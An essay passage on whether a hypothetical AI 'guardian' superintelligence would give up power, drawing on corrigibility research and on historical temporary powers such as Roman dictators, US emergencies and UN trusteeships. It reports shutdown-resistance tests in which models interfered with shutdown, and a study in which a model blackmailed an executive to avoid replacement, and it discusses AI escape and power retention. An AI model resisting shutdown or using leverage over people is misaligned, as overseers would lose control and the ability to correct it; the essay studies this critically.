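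Making a guardian unsure of its goals could give it a reason to listen to people, but Soares and colleagues doubted that this would be enough to make it safe. In their example, an AI tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and has to find out how. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfied people more, but it would still resist if they tried to stop it from drugging them. This is because it is unsure only about what satisfies people, not about whether to maximise their satisfaction. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had yet met all their requirements, even for the simple case of a shutdown button.

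The philosophy paper *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If such an AI learned how to escape human control, it would use that ability to reach its off-button, so no great harm would follow. Its shutdown would also warn people that their AIs had become dangerous. Soares and colleagues had raised the objection that the AI might manipulate people into switching it off, but the paper argues that this problem "is not so serious".

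The proposal may suit an AI that people are testing, but it is a poor design for a guardian. A guardian must be powerful enough to stop any attacker on Earth, so it could almost certainly reach its own off-button on the first day. To keep it working for 200 years, people would have to guard the button against the world's most capable system, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a guardian.

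### Shutdown tests on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let themselves be switched off. The models worked through a series of simple mathematics problems, and partway through they received a message that the computer would shut down if they continued. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The group's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported rates of up to 97 per cent for some models and prompt wordings.

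Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation, that the models had conflicting instructions and treated finishing the problems as more important. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, none of the models they tested resisted. This supports their explanation, but it does not make the behaviour harmless. A guardian would also have a job to finish and an instruction to stop, and its programmers might not foresee every case in which the two conflicted.

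Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message, which surprised the researchers. A guardian's duty to give up its power would also be a standing rule. But language models learn from their training how to treat different kinds of instruction, so the result may be weak evidence about other designs.

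Anthropic tested a situation closer to a handover in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Models managed email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them. In the main scenario, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the replacement would pursue the same goal, which is hard to explain as an attempt to protect that goal. Anthropic said it had deliberately left the models few other options and had not seen such behaviour in real use.

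These tests show that a language model can resist shutdown without being told to, and that small changes in wording can greatly affect whether it does. They provide very little evidence about what a guardian would do. The models had short tasks and no control over the world, and they may have suspected that the situations were artificial. A guardian might also have a completely different design. Even if it passed every such test, it would have done so while its makers could still switch it off. Real handovers during its term, such as returning one country's defences to human control in year 20, would be better evidence, although a guardian that planned to stay could give back one country and still keep its power.

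## What temporary powers in human government have done

Goertzel compared his AI Nanny to government, which he disliked but thought necessary because he expected armed gangs to take over without it. Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot. Human governments have often granted extraordinary powers for a limited time. Some of these powers ended on schedule, and others lasted for decades.

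### The Roman dictatorship

For about three centuries, the Roman Republic had something like a temporary guardian. In a crisis, one of the two consuls who led the state each year could name a dictator. The dictator outranked every other official but served for at most six months, usually to do one job, such as fighting a particular war or holding an election. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus left his farm to become dictator in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day.

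The consuls stayed in office under a dictator and could take over from him the next day. His soldiers were citizens with their own farms and had no particular reason to keep him in power.

The office fell out of use after 202 BC. Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war with an army loyal to him personally. He accepted no time limit. He killed thousands of opponents, rewrote the constitution and then resigned, although nobody could have made him. Within about ten years, other politicians had undone much of his work. Caesar became dictator for eleven days in 49 BC, for ten years in 46 BC and for life in early 44 BC. A group of senators killed him within two months.

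Sulla is the best human precedent for a guardian that leaves when nobody can force it to. But he gave up the dictatorship for his own reasons, which historians still debate, and Caesar, equally free to choose, kept the same office. The dictatorship's six-month limit had worked only while other people were strong enough to enforce it.

### American emergencies since 1979

In 1973, a Senate investigation found that the United States was still under four national emergencies, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. As The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains, an emergency now ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice of renewal.

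The oldest emergency still in force dates from 14 November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The number of emergencies in force has also grown, from 31 in January 2019 (Fortune, 2019) to around 40 in January 2025 (Little, 2025). The Preamble's title gives 48.

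Most of the older emergencies have ended, although these totals make it look as if emergencies never do. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* gives the status of each one as of June 2026. Presidents declared the first 30 on the list between November 1979 and January 2001, and have since revoked 22 of them. Six are still in force, one expired, and the status of one from 1980 is unclear because no president has ended or renewed it.

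Some of the 22 revocations only merged one emergency into another, but others followed a specific event. President George H. W. Bush ended the emergency over Nicaragua in 1990, after the opposition won an election there. He ended the emergency over South Africa in 1991. Congress had set conditions for lifting sanctions, including the release of Nelson Mandela, and Bush declared that South Africa had met them.

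The one-year limit had little effect. It permanently ended only one of the 30 emergencies, which concerned Russian uranium, and by then President Obama had declared a new emergency that protected the same property. Another emergency, over Iranian oil, lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, and then resumed. A fixed term is weak if the person who holds the power can renew it with a signature. That person also decides whether the emergency is over, because, as WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* notes, no law defines what an emergency is.

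### A surveillance law that lapsed

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 with an end date, and presidents cannot renew it by themselves. Congress extended it for long periods in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026 it added 10 days and then another 45, according to The Washington Times (2026). CyberScoop's *Congress kicks the can down the road on surveillance law (again)* (2026) called this "a regular ritual for the Hill".

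That June the House rejected another temporary extension by 218 votes to 198, and the law lapsed on the 12th, although the danger had not passed. AP's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) attributes the failure partly to Democrats' anger at President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. Other members had long wanted more protection for Americans whose messages the agencies collect incidentally. If people could dismiss a guardian the way Congress let this law lapse, they too might do it during an unrelated quarrel.

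Surveillance continued after the law lapsed. A court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force remain valid until they expire. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the programme. Days before the lapse, two senators had asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. In November, three senior officials asked Congress to restore the law.

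The end dates still did some good before 2026, because they gave critics a regular chance to bargain. When Congress extended the law in 2024, it also made the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data legally binding. Such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, though much of the drop came before the extension.

Other American laws have lapsed more completely. The federal ban on assault weapons expired in September 2004, ten years after it began. A section of the Patriot Act that let the government demand business records expired in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on terms, although older investigations could still use it. In both cases opponents only had to block an extension, which is much easier than passing a repeal.

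### Trust territories and temporary constitutions

After the Second World War, the United Nations put eleven former colonies of Germany, Italy and Japan under the administration of other states, which were to prepare them for self-government or independence. All eleven trusteeships ended, the last in October 1994, when Palau became independent. Italy had a ten-year term in Somalia, starting in 1950, and left a few months early.

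The administrators answered to a council at the United Nations, which received their reports, took petitions from the inhabitants, and sent missions to visit them. South Africa avoided this supervision. It had governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under an older mandate from the League of Nations, and it refused to accept a trusteeship. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed until 1990, after a long war and years of sanctions. The comparison is useful because the mandate and the trusteeships had similar purposes but very different supervision.

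In 1999 the United Nations began to govern East Timor and Kosovo. The mission in East Timor would end when its term ran out unless the Security Council voted to extend it. The Council extended the term twice, and the mission handed power to an elected government on 20 May 2002. The mission in Kosovo, after its first year, would continue until the Council voted to end it. It still existed in 2025, though Kosovo's own government had long since taken over most of its work. These rules only partly explain why one mission ended and the other continued. Indonesia had accepted East Timor's independence, whereas Serbia and Russia rejected Kosovo's, and Russia can veto any decision by the Council.

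East Timor's handover was only partly successful. Fighting broke out within the security forces in 2006, and the United Nations sent a new mission that stayed until 2012. But people there could survive a premature handover and get help afterwards. If a guardian left too early and somebody then released an engineered plague, there might be no survivors to help.

Temporary constitutions have also had mixed results. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 required an elected assembly to write a permanent one within two years of first meeting. The Constitutional Court had to check the new text against principles that the negotiators had already agreed on. The court rejected the first version, the assembly revised it, and the final constitution replaced the interim one in 1997. West Germany's founders meant their Basic Law of 1949 to last only until the country reunited. By 1990 it had worked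 so well that most politicians saw no reason to replace it, and it remains Germany's constitution.

### What larger samples add

History has examples to support either side, so it helps to look at studies of many emergencies. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them, or about 13 per cent, unlawful. According to a later version of the study, an emergency counted as unlawful if the government declared it unlawfully, broke the constitution's rules during it, or continued it for longer than the constitution allows.

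This figure is a limited measure of overstaying because it doesn't separate emergencies that lasted too long from the other two kinds of breach. It also leaves out emergencies that governments prolong lawfully, such as one that a president renews every year for half a century, if the constitution allows it.

Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. Unlawful emergencies were also more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, probably because a government has fewer opponents to suppress after a flood. Among the 97 emergencies that responded to domestic events, Bjørnskov and colleagues found more violations in countries whose constitutions listed more grounds for an emergency. A vague mandate would create a similar problem by giving a guardian many ways to justify staying.

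They also found more violations where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Perhaps governments that faced an extra veto were more tempted to bypass it. If so, requiring a guardian to get more approvals could backfire unless somebody can stop it from ignoring them. The result is only a correlation, though, and countries with second chambers differ from others in many ways.

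The pandemic reversed one of these patterns. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Unlawful behaviour was also more likely where the rule of law was stronger and where constitutions gave governments more freedom in an emergency. Institutions that restrain leaders in a familiar crisis may therefore be much less effective in a new situation, such as a guardian's handover.

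Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If 4 per cent of democracies would otherwise decline in a given year, about 7 per cent would do so during an emergency. The crisis behind an emergency can also weaken a democracy, so the emergency powers may not have caused all of the difference. They clearly mattered in Turkey, where the government declared a three-month emergency after the failed coup of July 2016 and kept it for two years. During that time, the government jailed tens of thousands of people, and voters narrowly approved a much stronger presidency.

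According to *Permanent Emergency*, a comparison of several constitutions, the hard part of providing for a state of emergency is designing "credible mechanisms to compel its end". Israel has been under a state of emergency since 1948. France ended its 2015 emergency after two years, but only once parliament had put several of the special powers into ordinary law. *Permanent Emergency* treats Germany as a partial exception because it has four kinds of emergency, each with formal limits. But Germany has never declared the most serious kind, a state of defence, so nobody knows how well the limits on it would work.

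### Why some powers ended

Outside enforcement made the biggest difference to whether temporary powers ended. Roman dictators before Sulla faced other officials and citizen soldiers, the administrators of trust territories faced the United Nations, and Congress could let a surveillance law expire without asking the agencies that used it. South Africa eventually left Namibia because other people made it expensive to stay. A guardian without rivals would, almost by definition, have no outside enforcer. It would also need little money to stay, because a guardian that controls the world's robots and factories can supply itself, whereas the United Nations had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars a year to govern East Timor.

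Temporary power is also easier to give up when the task is narrow. Cincinnatus could see that he had rescued the army, and Bush could check whether Mandela was free. Preventing every global catastrophe is a task that never finishes. The kind of limited task Yudkowsky later preferred could be finished, but other dangers would remain afterward.

A ready successor is the condition people could most easily provide under a guardian. They could keep their own parliaments, courts and inspectors running throughout its term, with real work to do, as the Romans kept their consuls. But even a good successor cannot make the guardian hand over power.

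So most of what has ended temporary powers in the past would not apply to a guardian without rivals. It would leave only if its own goals led it to. Sulla apparently gave up power for his own reasons, but he is only one example, and few people would want to stake the future on a guardian doing the same.

### Is corruption by power only human?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel answered gloomy lessons from history by pointing out that the rulers were human. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that people fear power because they live among humans, "who have an innate tendency to abuse power". He thought this tendency had evolved because it brought specific advantages, so he saw no reason to expect it in minds in general. Goertzel argued in 2011 that humans are not built as rational, goal-oriented systems, whereas the Nanny would be.

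Yudkowsky explained the evolutionary argument more fully in 2008. In his example, a young man sincerely believes that the chiefs of his tribe are corrupt and that he would rule better. People trust him because he isn't lying. Once in power, he enjoys it, takes more wives and more meat for his children, and leaves more descendants. Evolution would therefore favour people who start out honest and change when they gain power. An AI has no such ancestors, so it would have no reason to develop this tendency unless something in its design or training put it there.

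Goetz, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays, objected that Yudkowsky had told a just-so story about why people *see* their rulers as corrupt, assumed that the rulers really are, and never defined "corrupt". These complaints about the evidence are fair, but the main point does not depend on the story. Whatever makes human rulers greedy, there is no particular reason to expect it in a mind with a completely different origin.

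The argument is weaker for AIs that learn from people. Yudkowsky and Goertzel were thinking of systems with goals deliberately chosen by their makers. Today's language models learn first from enormous amounts of human writing, much of it by or about people who abused power. A model that can write a convincing speech for a tyrant has learned something about how tyrants think. Whether it would act like one if it held power probably depends on its later training, but its makers could not rule out human vices just because it isn't human.

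Yudkowsky also called his verdict that a Friendly AI should gather power "strictly contingent" on the assumption that only humans are corruptible, and he wanted the AI to be able to reconsider it. This is a good safeguard if the AI examines the question before it takes power. If it does so afterwards, power may already have corrupted its judgment.

### Staying without ambition

Some powers last even when nobody is greedy, so a perfect defence against ambition would not guarantee a handover. A comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?* describes well-meaning rulers who do harm because the people around them praise all their ideas. The commenter saw this as a strong argument for an official opposition. An AI guardian might have a similar problem if it consulted mainly copies of itself. It might also learn that people praise it more when it agrees with them.

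Well-meaning officials who keep a temporary power probably do so most often because they fear what might happen after it ends. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said in KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) that the lapse of Section 702 was clearly not "a horrific risk". He still thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid, and added, "We can make it zero." An official can honestly make this argument at every deadline. The harm from extending a power once is usually small and hard to see, while an attack the day after it ended would be front-page news.

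Some of this fear is about blame, which an AI without a career might not care about. But a guardian that cares about people would still consider the deaths it expected after it left, and if it had been built to be very cautious, it might give them more weight than a human official would. Its conscientiousness could therefore make it harder to dismiss.

The longer people depend on a temporary power, the more reasonable it becomes to fear ending it. The American government says that Section 702 information contributes to more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing. An official could hesitate to switch off such a source without wanting power for its own sake. When Palau became independent in 1994, the United States remained responsible for its defence by agreement. People who had relied on a guardian superintelligence for two centuries would be far more dependent.

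The holder of a power can also be wrong about when other people are ready. In 1954, a United Nations mission visited Tanganyika, a trust territory under British rule that is now the mainland of Tanzania. It suggested that the territory could govern itself within 20 to 25 years. The British government objected to setting such a timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, seven years after the visit.

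British officials could have misjudged Tanganyika's readiness for independence without being greedy. They saw a country with few graduates and little experience of national politics, but it was like that partly because they had been running it themselves. A guardian would make the same mistake if it took people's lack of practice with dangerous technology as proof that they could not handle it. In Tanganyika, a popular independence movement won elections and made the British reconsider. People under a guardian could organise and vote too, but they would have much less bargaining power, because the British needed Tanganyikans to help run the country and a guardian with its own robots would not need anyone.
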